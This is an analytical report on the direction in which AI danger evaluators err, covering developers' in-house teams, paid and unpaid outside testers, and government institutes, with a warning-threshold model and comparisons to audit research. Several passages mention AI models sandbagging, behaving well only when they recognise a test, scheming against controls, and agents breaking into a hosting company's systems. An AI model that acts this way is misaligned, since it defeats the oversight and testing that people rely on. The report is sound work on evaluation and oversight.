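# Which Way AI Evaluators Err About Danger: Developers, Contractors and Governments Compared

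## Who tests AI models for danger, and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, test them for danger before release. Outside organisations and government institutes test many of the same models. The testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might deceive or evade the people in charge of it. Their findings inform decisions about when to release a model and with what restrictions. A tester can be wrong by passing a dangerous model or by raising an alarm about a harmless one. The consequences of each mistake vary from tester to tester, which is a reason to suspect that testers err in different directions.

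### Three kinds of evaluator

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped every evaluation in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that an in-house team of the developer's own employees ran them.

In-house teams can run experiments that few outsiders could attempt. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, its staff retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it could reach a dangerous level in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it. It explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations beyond the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise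 to do such work. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure.

The drawback of in-house testing is that the people who give the verdict work for the company that wants to release the model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list this conflict of interest among the key difficulties in choosing who should design the tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given its record in other industries.

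An outside tester is a non-government organisation that tests a model by arrangement with its developer. The best known is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests how much models know and can do in biology. The consulting company Accenture is a newcomer. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to test its models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

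Accenture's staff will be embedded evaluators, which are outside testers who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR and two research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The depth of such access is in dispute. Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on terms that Transluce considers well short of that.

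Some outside testers are paid contractors. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Unpaid testers receive no fee but still get something of value, such as access or computing credits. In Transluce's OpenAI pilot, OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

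An organisation's label can also change between engagements. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, refuses money from others, and discloses which is which, so it is sometimes a paid contractor and sometimes an unpaid tester. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline. OpenAI, Apollo Research and SecureBio all rule out payment that depends on the result. Whether the hope of another contract could influence results in a similar but less visible way is a separate question.

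Some governments test models through their own institutes. The United Kingdom's began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to give the US institute early access to its next frontier model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. OpenAI still lists both institutes among the bodies it works with.

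According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, state-backed evaluators can use national security information and expertise in their tests. Nonprofits usually cannot, which matters because a detailed account of how an attack would unfold often depends on sensitive knowledge about the attackers. Government institutes and outside testers are not entirely separate, however. METR receives funding from the UK institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

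### From a threat to a release decision

A danger evaluation is a series of linked steps. Suppose the threat is that a criminal with little technical skill could use a model to break into a company's network. The evaluator first works out which abilities the criminal lacks and the model might supply.

An evaluator can't test this by having the model attack a real company, so they build a substitute. A common one is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a piece of hidden text on a target computer. The evaluator might write twenty of these exercises and have people attempt them too, to compare the model's results with theirs.

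The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. With a bare instruction, the model solves 6 of the 20. It solves 12 after the evaluator improves the instructions, adds software tools, lets it retry after mistakes and gets past the safeguards that make it refuse such requests.

The evaluator compares this score with a threshold. If experts judged beforehand that a model solving 10 or more would give the criminal what he lacks, a score of 6 falls below the threshold and 12 above it. The release decision comes last. A score of 6 would support a clean verdict, a finding that lets the developer proceed without new restrictions. A score of 12 would call for stronger safeguards, a delay or perhaps a release to selected customers only.

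Real evaluations follow this outline but are more complicated. The AI Security Institute combines automated tests with attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help, and sometimes with studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Developers also tend to test, fix and retest a model several times before they decide. In September 2026 OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, was so capable that it needed additional safety measures before launch, as Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. A main concern was Astra's skill at spotting security vulnerabilities. This in-house verdict went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest, and any account of bias in in-house teams has to allow for that.

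### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The hacking example is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a current example, METR's assessment of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Other evaluations test propensity, which is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one such project, in which six staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.

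Capability tests and propensity tests go wrong differently. If a model breaks into the practice network, that is fairly strong evidence that it has the capability, unless it had seen the solution before. Failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with a better set-up. Either result on a propensity test is open to argument. A model that lies in a contrived scenario may never lie to a customer, and one that behaves well may do so only because it has recognised the test.

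That last possibility worries many people in the field. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. The same problem can spoil capability tests if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal. He also thinks it is very difficult to learn much from results about settings other than the ones tested.

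### Missed dangers and false alarms

A missed danger is a verdict that a model is safe, or below a danger threshold, when it is not. In the hacking example, the evaluator misses the danger if it tests the model with only the bare instruction and reports 6 out of 20, and criminals later reach 12 with better tools.

A false alarm is a verdict that a model is dangerous, or above a danger threshold, when it is not. This can happen if the evaluator spent weeks adjusting the tools on the same twenty exercises it then used for the score. On fresh exercises, the model might solve only 7. The AI Security Institute warns of this and uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing. A false alarm can also come from the substitute, if the practice network had no defenders and real networks do.

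Both definitions assume that there is a fact about the model to check the verdict against, and hedged verdicts are harder to check. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its own risk framework. That statement can be true even if the model turns out to be well below that level. But it led to the same controls as a firm warning would have, so it makes sense to count it as a warning and to ask later whether the danger was there.

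### Bias, noise and the question to settle

Any evaluator will make some errors of both kinds by chance. If each of the twenty exercises is a coin toss for the model, it will solve 10 on average, but only about three runs in four will give a score between 8 and 12. This scatter, called noise, pushes some verdicts up and others down. More testing reduces it. With ten times as many exercises, the scatter as a share of the total would shrink by about two thirds.

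Bias is error that consistently runs in one direction, and more testing doesn't correct it. If a poor set-up halves the model's score, running two hundred exercises will produce a more precise figure that is still half of what it should be. An evaluator can believe every word of its report and still be biased, because it stopped looking when the answer was convenient or resolved each doubtful case the same way.

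An evaluator's lean is better measured by comparing its warning threshold, the probability of danger at which it issues a warning, with the probability at which a warning would be best for society as a whole. If its threshold is higher than that, it gives too few warnings, and if lower, too many. Counting which error is more common can mislead, because if missing a dangerous model does far more harm than delaying a harmless one, a good evaluator should accept several false alarms to avoid one missed danger, and most of its errors will be false alarms.

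Which way do in-house teams, paid contractors, unpaid testers and government institutes each tend to err, and whose errors are most likely to stay hidden? The questions are connected because undiscovered errors are not counted, so an evaluator whose mistakes stay hidden may look better balanced than it is.

### Four places where bias can enter

An evaluator's verdict depends partly on what it tests and when. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. An evaluator that tests only the areas where a model is weak can report accurate numbers and still miss the danger. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external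 testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Testing a model with its safeguards removed, by contrast, can lead readers to overestimate the danger, because it measures the model's underlying ability and they may take the result as a description of the released product.

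A verdict can also be wrong because of how hard the tester looks. The AI Security Institute concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out what a well-motivated attacker might. OpenAI likewise points out that an agent's performance depends on the surrounding set-up, or "harness", as well as on the model. Weak effort mostly leads testers to miss dangers, and the institute's procedure shows how this could happen. It begins with quick automated tests and moves on to slower expert work, which can take several weeks, if the early results look worrying or surprising. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but a misleadingly low early score may mean that the expert work never happens. The institute lists such false negatives as an open problem.

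A verdict also depends on the threshold for danger. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold. Otherwise, an evaluator can see the score first and then decide what it means. The burden of proof matters at least as much as the threshold. The same results may neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out, and an evaluator that requires proof of danger will then clear a model that a more cautious one would restrict.

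Publication is the last point at which bias can enter. If testers or developers released only some of their findings, the public record would be skewed even if every test were unbiased. System cards often give few details about how evaluators reached their results, and developers can substantially influence what outside testers publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

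## How an evaluator's own costs change its verdict

Evaluators seldom finish their tests certain whether a model is dangerous, but they still have to give a verdict. In the hacking example, an evaluator might see a model solve 9 of the 20 exercises, one short of the line, and think there is a 30% chance that it could give the criminal what he lacks. Two evaluators that agree on every test result and on the 30% may give opposite verdicts if being wrong would have different consequences for each.

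Financial auditors face a similar choice. When they sign off a company's accounts, they must decide whether to add a "going-concern" warning, which tells investors there is substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. The auditor has missed a danger if the company fails without a warning, and has raised a false alarm if the company survives after one. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* (Gu, Simunic and Hui, 2018) derives the probability of failure at which an auditor that cared only about its own costs would begin to warn. With two additions, the derivation also works for AI evaluators.

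### The warning threshold

After testing, the evaluator believes the model is dangerous with probability p. A warning about a harmless model is a false alarm. The evaluator loses L_F from a false alarm only if someone able to punish it finds out, which happens with probability v_F. The model is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss from a warning is (1 − p)·v_F·L_F.

If the evaluator gives a clean verdict and the model is dangerous, it has missed a danger. This costs it L_M if the error comes to light, with probability v_M, so the expected cost is p·v_M·L_M. A clean verdict also brings the evaluator a benefit, B, whether or not the verdict is right. For an in-house team B might be an earlier release, and for a paid contractor the client's goodwill. An evaluator that minimises its own expected costs therefore warns when

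p·v_M·L_M > (1 − p)·v_F·L_F + B

Collecting the terms in p gives the warning threshold, t:

t = (v_F·L_F + B) / (v_F·L_F + v_M·L_M)

The evaluator warns when p is above t. Anything that makes missed dangers more visible or more damaging to the evaluator lowers t, and a larger benefit from a clean verdict raises it. Each L is an average that includes cases where an error becomes known but the evaluator faces no consequences. Those cases can be common. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in only 93 of 533 cases of misreported accounts.

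Society has a threshold too. If a missed danger does harm H_M to everyone affected and a false alarm does harm H_F, the best point at which to warn is

t* = H_F / (H_F + H_M)

There is no visibility term here, because the harm is the same whether or not anyone traces it to the evaluator. There is also no B, because H_F, society's loss when a false alarm holds back a harmless model, already includes the benefit of releasing that model.

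An evaluator can set the right threshold while bearing only part of the harm its errors do to society. If B is zero and the evaluator bears a hundredth of each harm, t equals t*, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms. A positive B moves t away from t* because it adds to only one side of that ratio.

Gu and colleagues' formula is the special case in which false alarms are always visible and B is zero. They count the loss of a client's future business as part of the cost of a false alarm. That makes sense in auditing, where a client that does go bankrupt has little future business to offer. But a developer whose model is dangerous will still be in business next year and can hire a different tester. An AI evaluator may therefore lose business over a warning even when the warning is correct, which is why B must be a separate term.

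### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose society loses 90 units from a missed danger and 10 from a false alarm. The social threshold t* is then 0.10, so an evaluator should warn whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 10%.

| Evaluator | Expected cost of a missed danger (v_M·L_M) | Expected cost of a false alarm (v_F·L_F) | Benefit of a clean verdict (B) | Threshold (t) |
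|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Paid contractor | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Government institute | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Government institute that fears losing access | 30 | 1 | 5 | 0.19 |

For the model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost to society is 27 if the evaluator clears it and 7 if the evaluator warns about it, so a warning is better for society. For the in-house team, clearing the model has an expected cost of 3 and a benefit of 3, for a net cost of zero, while a warning would have a cost of 3.5. The team therefore clears the model, as does the paid contractor. The government institute issues a warning whether or not it fears losing access.

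Commercial interest (B) accounts for less than half of the gap between the in-house team's high threshold and society's. With B at zero, the team's threshold would still be 0.33, because a missed danger costs the team only twice as much as a false alarm, whereas it costs society nine times as much. With the other numbers unchanged, the team's expected cost of a missed danger would have to rise from 10 to 75 to lower its threshold to 0.10.

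The paid contractor has the highest threshold for reporting danger. It gains less from a clean verdict than the in-house team does, but it also loses less when it misses a danger. A small stake in the outcome therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality. Neither does being unpaid, since a tester with no fee to protect may still value its access or computing credits.

The government institute's threshold starts at 0.03, on the other side of the social threshold. The institute would warn about a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, even though a clean verdict would cost society less (4.5 against 9.5). But suppose it depends on developers' voluntary cooperation and expects a warning to put that at risk. If keeping access is worth 5 units to the institute, its threshold rises to 0.19, and it goes from giving too many warnings to giving too few. It would then clear a model with a 15% chance of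 being dangerous, even though a warning would cost society less. The institute's threshold exceeds the social one whenever the value of access, B, is above 2.1.

These comparisons also depend on t*, and people disagree about its value. Someone who thinks a missed danger and a false alarm do about equal harm would set t* at 0.50 and find the in-house team in the example close to unbiased. Someone who thinks a missed danger is a hundred times worse would set it at about 0.01 and find that even the government institute that isn't afraid of losing access warns too rarely.

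### Evaluators that never warn, or always do

If nobody ever discovers missed dangers, v_M is zero and the formula reduces to t = 1 + B/(v_F·L_F). If B is positive, t is greater than 1, so the evaluator never warns, even when it is certain that a model is dangerous.

The same thing can happen well before visibility reaches zero, because t passes 1 as soon as B exceeds v_M·L_M. Suppose the in-house team's expected cost of 10 comes from a loss of 20 and a 50% chance of exposure. If the chance of exposure drops below 15%, the expected cost of a missed danger falls below the 3 units the team gains from a clean verdict, and the team has no reason of its own ever to warn. OpenAI's cautious verdict on Astra shows that in-house teams are not always in this position. Either OpenAI expected to lose more from a missed danger than from the delay, or something the formula leaves out influenced its verdict.

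B can also be negative, if the evaluator gains more from a warning than from a clean verdict. A tester might win publicity or funding by finding something alarming. If the paid contractor in the example gained 2 units from a warning and nothing from a clean verdict, its threshold would fall from 0.57 to 0.14. At 3 units it would reach zero, and the contractor would warn about every model with any chance of being dangerous. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) considers a government that pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe AI company they catch, and worries that the auditors might fake or exaggerate their findings, especially when companies are behaving well. A rating system could have the same effect if it gave the highest marks to auditors that report unsafe behaviour and those marks led to future work.

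### Looking less hard

The formula starts from the evaluator's belief after testing, and the quality of that belief depends on how hard the evaluator looked. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The probability equals the chance of discovering a problem multiplied by the chance of reporting it once discovered. An evaluator that finds 90% of dangers and reports half of those scores 45%, the same as one that finds half and reports 90% of those.

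DeAngelo defines audit quality as the probability, as judged by the market, that an auditor will find and report a breach. Outsiders can't watch the work and have to guess at its quality, so an evaluator that cuts back on effort may keep its reputation for some time. For AI evaluators, the definition also has the problem that it ignores false alarms. An auditor that reported every real breach and several imaginary ones would rate as highly as one that reported only the real ones.

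An evaluator that tests too little misses dangers even when its threshold for warning is right. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, that the evaluator warns when the probability of danger is above 10%, and that its tests never flag a harmless model. A thorough test finds 18 of the 20, leaving 2 dangerous models among the 82 that pass, or about 2%. A hasty test finds only 6, leaving 14 among 94, or about 15%. An evaluator that mistakes its hasty test for a thorough one will think each passing model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and clear all 94, even though the actual chance is above its threshold.

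An evaluator that knew how weak its test was would warn about all 94 models instead, and 80 of those warnings would be false alarms. So poor testing can lead to either error, depending on how candid the evaluator is about it. But candour doesn't always prevent missed dangers. If only 80 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, the hasty test finds 24 of them and passes the other 56. Each model that passes then has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, which is below the threshold, so the evaluator is right to clear it given what it knows. The thorough test would have passed only 8 dangerous models.

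An evaluator's own costs also affect whether it runs the thorough test. In this last case, the thorough test finds 48 more dangerous models in every 1,000. If a correct warning prevents all the harm, that is worth about 4.3 units per model tested to society, on the invented numbers above. It is worth only about 0.3 to the in-house team, which avoids an expected cost of 10 for each danger found but gives up the 3 units a clean verdict would have brought. It is worth about 0.1 to the paid contractor and about 1.2 to the government institute that fears losing access. Without that fear, false alarms cost the institute so little that it would warn about every model after a hasty test. It would then gain only about 0.7 from the thorough test, mainly by avoiding false alarms. If the thorough test cost 1 unit more per model than the hasty one, only the institute that fears losing access would have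 a reason of its own to run it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study the effect of weak tests in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test detects as the evaluator's estimate. In one illustration, the danger line is at 5, and an evaluator with fairly insensitive tests has just under a 10% chance of never noticing that a model has crossed it. The chance rises to 40% if the evaluator has hardly any tests for dangers above level 6. With the same gap above level 6 but tests four times as sensitive below it, the chance is only about 10%.

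Bova and his co-authors expect competition between developers to produce this kind of gap, because investment in new tests falls as the rewards for a fast release grow. Earlier investment keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but then they suddenly fall behind, at a point when people may have come to trust them. Bova and his co-authors rule out false positives to keep the mathematics manageable, so every error in their analysis is an underestimate, and it can't show whether underestimates are more common than overestimates.

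### Developers that adapt to the evaluator

In the cases so far, the developer ignores who is testing its model, but in practice it may decide how careful to be after seeing how good the evaluator is. *Both eyes open* models this situation using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn others the most.

The game has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good detection tools, which lower its payoff by 1 unit. With the tools, it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and without them it never does. The government pays the auditors but can't tell which ones have invested. The companies can tell, and they decide whether to develop their AI safely once they know which kind of auditor they face.

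A flat fee from the government makes no difference, because auditors receive it whether or not they have the tools. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, although it looks more efficient. Companies behave safely when they face a well-equipped auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors learn that the tools are unprofitable and stop buying them, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely. A payment to every auditor does work if the government takes it back when it learns that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Bova calls this a "vigilant" incentive. The payment has to be large enough to cover the extra cost of the tools.

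In the threshold formula, a bounty makes B negative and leads to too many alarms, whereas in the game it leads auditors to stop looking. Both could happen, because the formula describes how evaluators treat doubtful evidence and the game describes how much evidence they gather. The vigilant payment fits the formula better. It raises L_M, the evaluator's loss from a missed danger, without raising the reward for a clean verdict that is correct, or that is wrong but goes unnoticed. It works only if v_M is above zero. Without monitoring it amounts to a flat fee, so Bova insists that governments monitor AI incidents themselves.

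Bova also compares private auditors with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies at the same 60% rate. The regulator deters all unsafe development in the cases where society would want it to. But it also slows companies down when the risk is low enough that society would rather they went ahead, and the resulting loss is much larger than under private auditing. This resembles the government institute's low threshold in the invented example, but it is weak support for it because the result follows largely from Bova's assumption that the regulator always invests in good detection. Private auditors come out better partly because they give up when investing in detection doesn't pay, and society needs them less in those cases.

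*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), another game that Bova co-wrote, gives regulators incentives of their own. Government rewards for good work can keep them diligent, as can users who adopt AI only if regulators have performed well in the past. Those users need to know how regulators have performed, so a follow-up, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), adds commentators who may or may not investigate properly. In the formula, v_M then depends on whether a third party thinks investigating is worth the effort.

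Wary users may not improve matters. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models played regulators, developers and users. The regulators and developers tended to behave worse when users' trust was conditional, and were more likely to behave well when it was full. Language models playing a game may be a poor guide to how institutions behave, but this result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the earlier one.

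### Beliefs, habits and repeat business

Probably few people who give verdicts think like the evaluator in the formula, who believes there is a 30% chance of danger and clears the model anyway. Blay (2005), in *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process*, tracked 48 audit managers as they gathered information about a company and suggested what kind of report to give. Managers with reason to fear losing the client read the information as a sign that the company would survive, and were more likely to leave out a warning. Those facing a high risk of lawsuits read it as a sign of failure and were more likely to warn. How they read the evidence explained the whole effect on their reports, so Blay thinks it unlikely that they consciously chose a convenient verdict.

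Pressure changed the evaluator's estimate of the danger (p), not its threshold (t). Either change may lead to the same verdict, because an evaluator that has lowered its estimate from 30% to 8% under pressure will clear a model even with a threshold of 10%. But the remedy is different, since defining thresholds in advance, as the AI Security Institute aims to do, doesn't help much if the estimate has shifted. Bova and colleagues list a version of this problem among the barriers to good testing, in which people dismiss an early warning as a false positive, often close to a deadline, and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

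Evaluators can also shift their thresholds without announcing it. Davis and Ashton (2002), in *Threshold adjustment in response to asymmetric loss functions*, inferred experienced auditors' thresholds from the probabilities they gave and the warnings they issued. The thresholds were lower for a company in deeper trouble, where missing a failure was the bigger worry. When the researchers asked some of the auditors for their thresholds directly, the figures they gave did not show this drop. An AI evaluator's published threshold may likewise differ from the one it applies, and comparing its probability estimates with its verdicts would show whether it does.

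The formula also leaves out professional norms. *There's No Place Like Home* examines whether auditors' readiness to issue going-concern warnings follows the habits of the state they work in. The auditors who were readier to warn raised more false alarms but did not miss fewer failures. Lowering the threshold for a warning should normally reduce missed failures as well as add false alarms, so this pattern is hard to explain by auditors weighing their costs and looks more like custom. AI evaluators are a young profession, and many of them know one another, so similar customs could spread among them and make them either more or less ready to warn.

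The formula also treats each verdict as a one-off, whereas evaluators and developers deal with each other repeatedly. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's argument about repeated dealings, in which auditors bid below cost to win a new client and make the money back from later fees. This gives the client some power over the auditor, which would lose those fees if the client left. But an auditor caught bending its report to please one client could lose the others too, so its income from them serves as a "collateral bond" for its honesty. This bond is larger for auditors with more clients.

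In the invented example, if the paid contractor had five similar clients and would lose all of them after a missed danger came to light, its expected cost might rise from 4 to 20. Its threshold would then fall from 0.57 to 0.17, much closer to the social threshold of 0.10. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall significantly with experience of a client, which the explanation of fees depends on. They also find the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a problem very vague. The argument is harder still to apply to AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist tester can't spread its business over many clients and losing even one would hurt it.

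## How payment, access and commercial interest bias a verdict

An evaluator's benefit from a clean verdict, the B in the threshold formula, is hard to measure in AI. Nobody has randomly varied who pays AI evaluators and compared their verdicts. Economists ran an experiment of this kind with pollution auditors in India, and it is probably the best evidence from any field on how incentives affect what an evaluator reports.

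### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

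In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose half of 473 factories. For two years, these factories had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits called back-checks. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

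Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new arrangement cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The factories then reduced their emissions, and the dirtiest ones reduced them most, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each auditor's reports across the two. These auditors were more truthful about factories in the new scheme than about factories that had hired them directly. The scheme is therefore unlikely to have worked by attracting more honest people.

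In the threshold formula, random assignment and central payment reduced B, because a lenient report no longer helped an auditor win business. The back-checks made missed dangers more visible (v_M), and the accuracy bonus increased the auditor's loss from missing them (L_M). These changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much payment mattered by itself. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

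The invented numbers from the previous section illustrate the same point. If the paid contractor gained nothing from a clean verdict, its threshold would drop from 0.57 to 0.43, still far above the social threshold of 0.10. Reaching 0.10 would also require its expected loss from a missed danger to rise from 4 to 27. Changing who pays may therefore achieve little unless somebody also checks the work.

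Back-checks are harder to arrange for AI. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second team can repeat a hacking test on a model, but if the practice network is unrealistic, both teams will get the same misleading result. The Gujarat experiment is also much better evidence about missed dangers than about false alarms, since an auditor working for a polluter has little reason to exaggerate the pollution.

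### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. At first Moody's gave the higher ratings. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared.

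A general improvement in bonds can't explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. The rise also appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, as one would expect if payment were the cause. Jiang and colleagues judged the size of the conflict from the fees they expected S&P to earn and from the bonds' credit quality.

A higher rating isn't necessarily inflated, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. One possible reason is that companies share more information with an agency they have hired. If so, payment by the developer could make an AI evaluator both friendlier and better informed.

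More recent ratings show no simple advantage for charging either issuers or investors. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and its accuracy was similar or lower. Who pays an evaluator is therefore a poor predictor of how strict it will be compared with others, even if a change in payment can shift a given evaluator's verdicts.

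### In-house teams

A developer can't sell access to a model before releasing it, so a warning that delays the release costs the developer money, especially when competitors are about to release similar models. Developers also pay many employees partly in shares, which gives individual testers a stake in the outcome. That stake was unusually large at Anthropic in November 2026, when the company was preparing for what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

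Outsiders usually can't see whether a launch date cut an in-house test short, but they can sometimes check the reasoning a developer publishes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also criticised a later Anthropic report for understating how fast the company's AI development was accelerating. Both reports were more reassuring than METR thought the evidence allowed, though two reports from one company are a small sample.

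An in-house tester also has a career to protect. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to pass on bad news. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

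Testers may do better when their employer keeps them away from the business side. Duflo and her co-authors cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. Both teams worked for the same company, so ownership can't explain the difference. An AI developer could similarly prevent the people responsible for a launch from influencing its testers' pay and promotion, although the testers would still work for a company that wanted to sell the model.

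The pressure to release doesn't always win, as OpenAI's cautious verdict on Astra showed.

### How much time outside testers get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra's biological abilities before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then got only four days, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

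Short deadlines mostly lead evaluators to miss dangers, because they leave less time for elicitation. A tester can reduce the harm by stating plainly how limited its testing was, as SecureBio did, but the developer that set the deadline usually still decides what the resulting evidence means.

An outside tester that refuses such terms might not get to test the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". No law requires them to use outside evaluators, though the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so.

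OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators show how an evaluator can stand to lose future access. After a six-week pilot, OpenAI and Transluce intend to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would get deeper access and see how test results affect release decisions. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, and a broader second assessment depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. In both cases, the more valuable access would come only after OpenAI had seen the first findings. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

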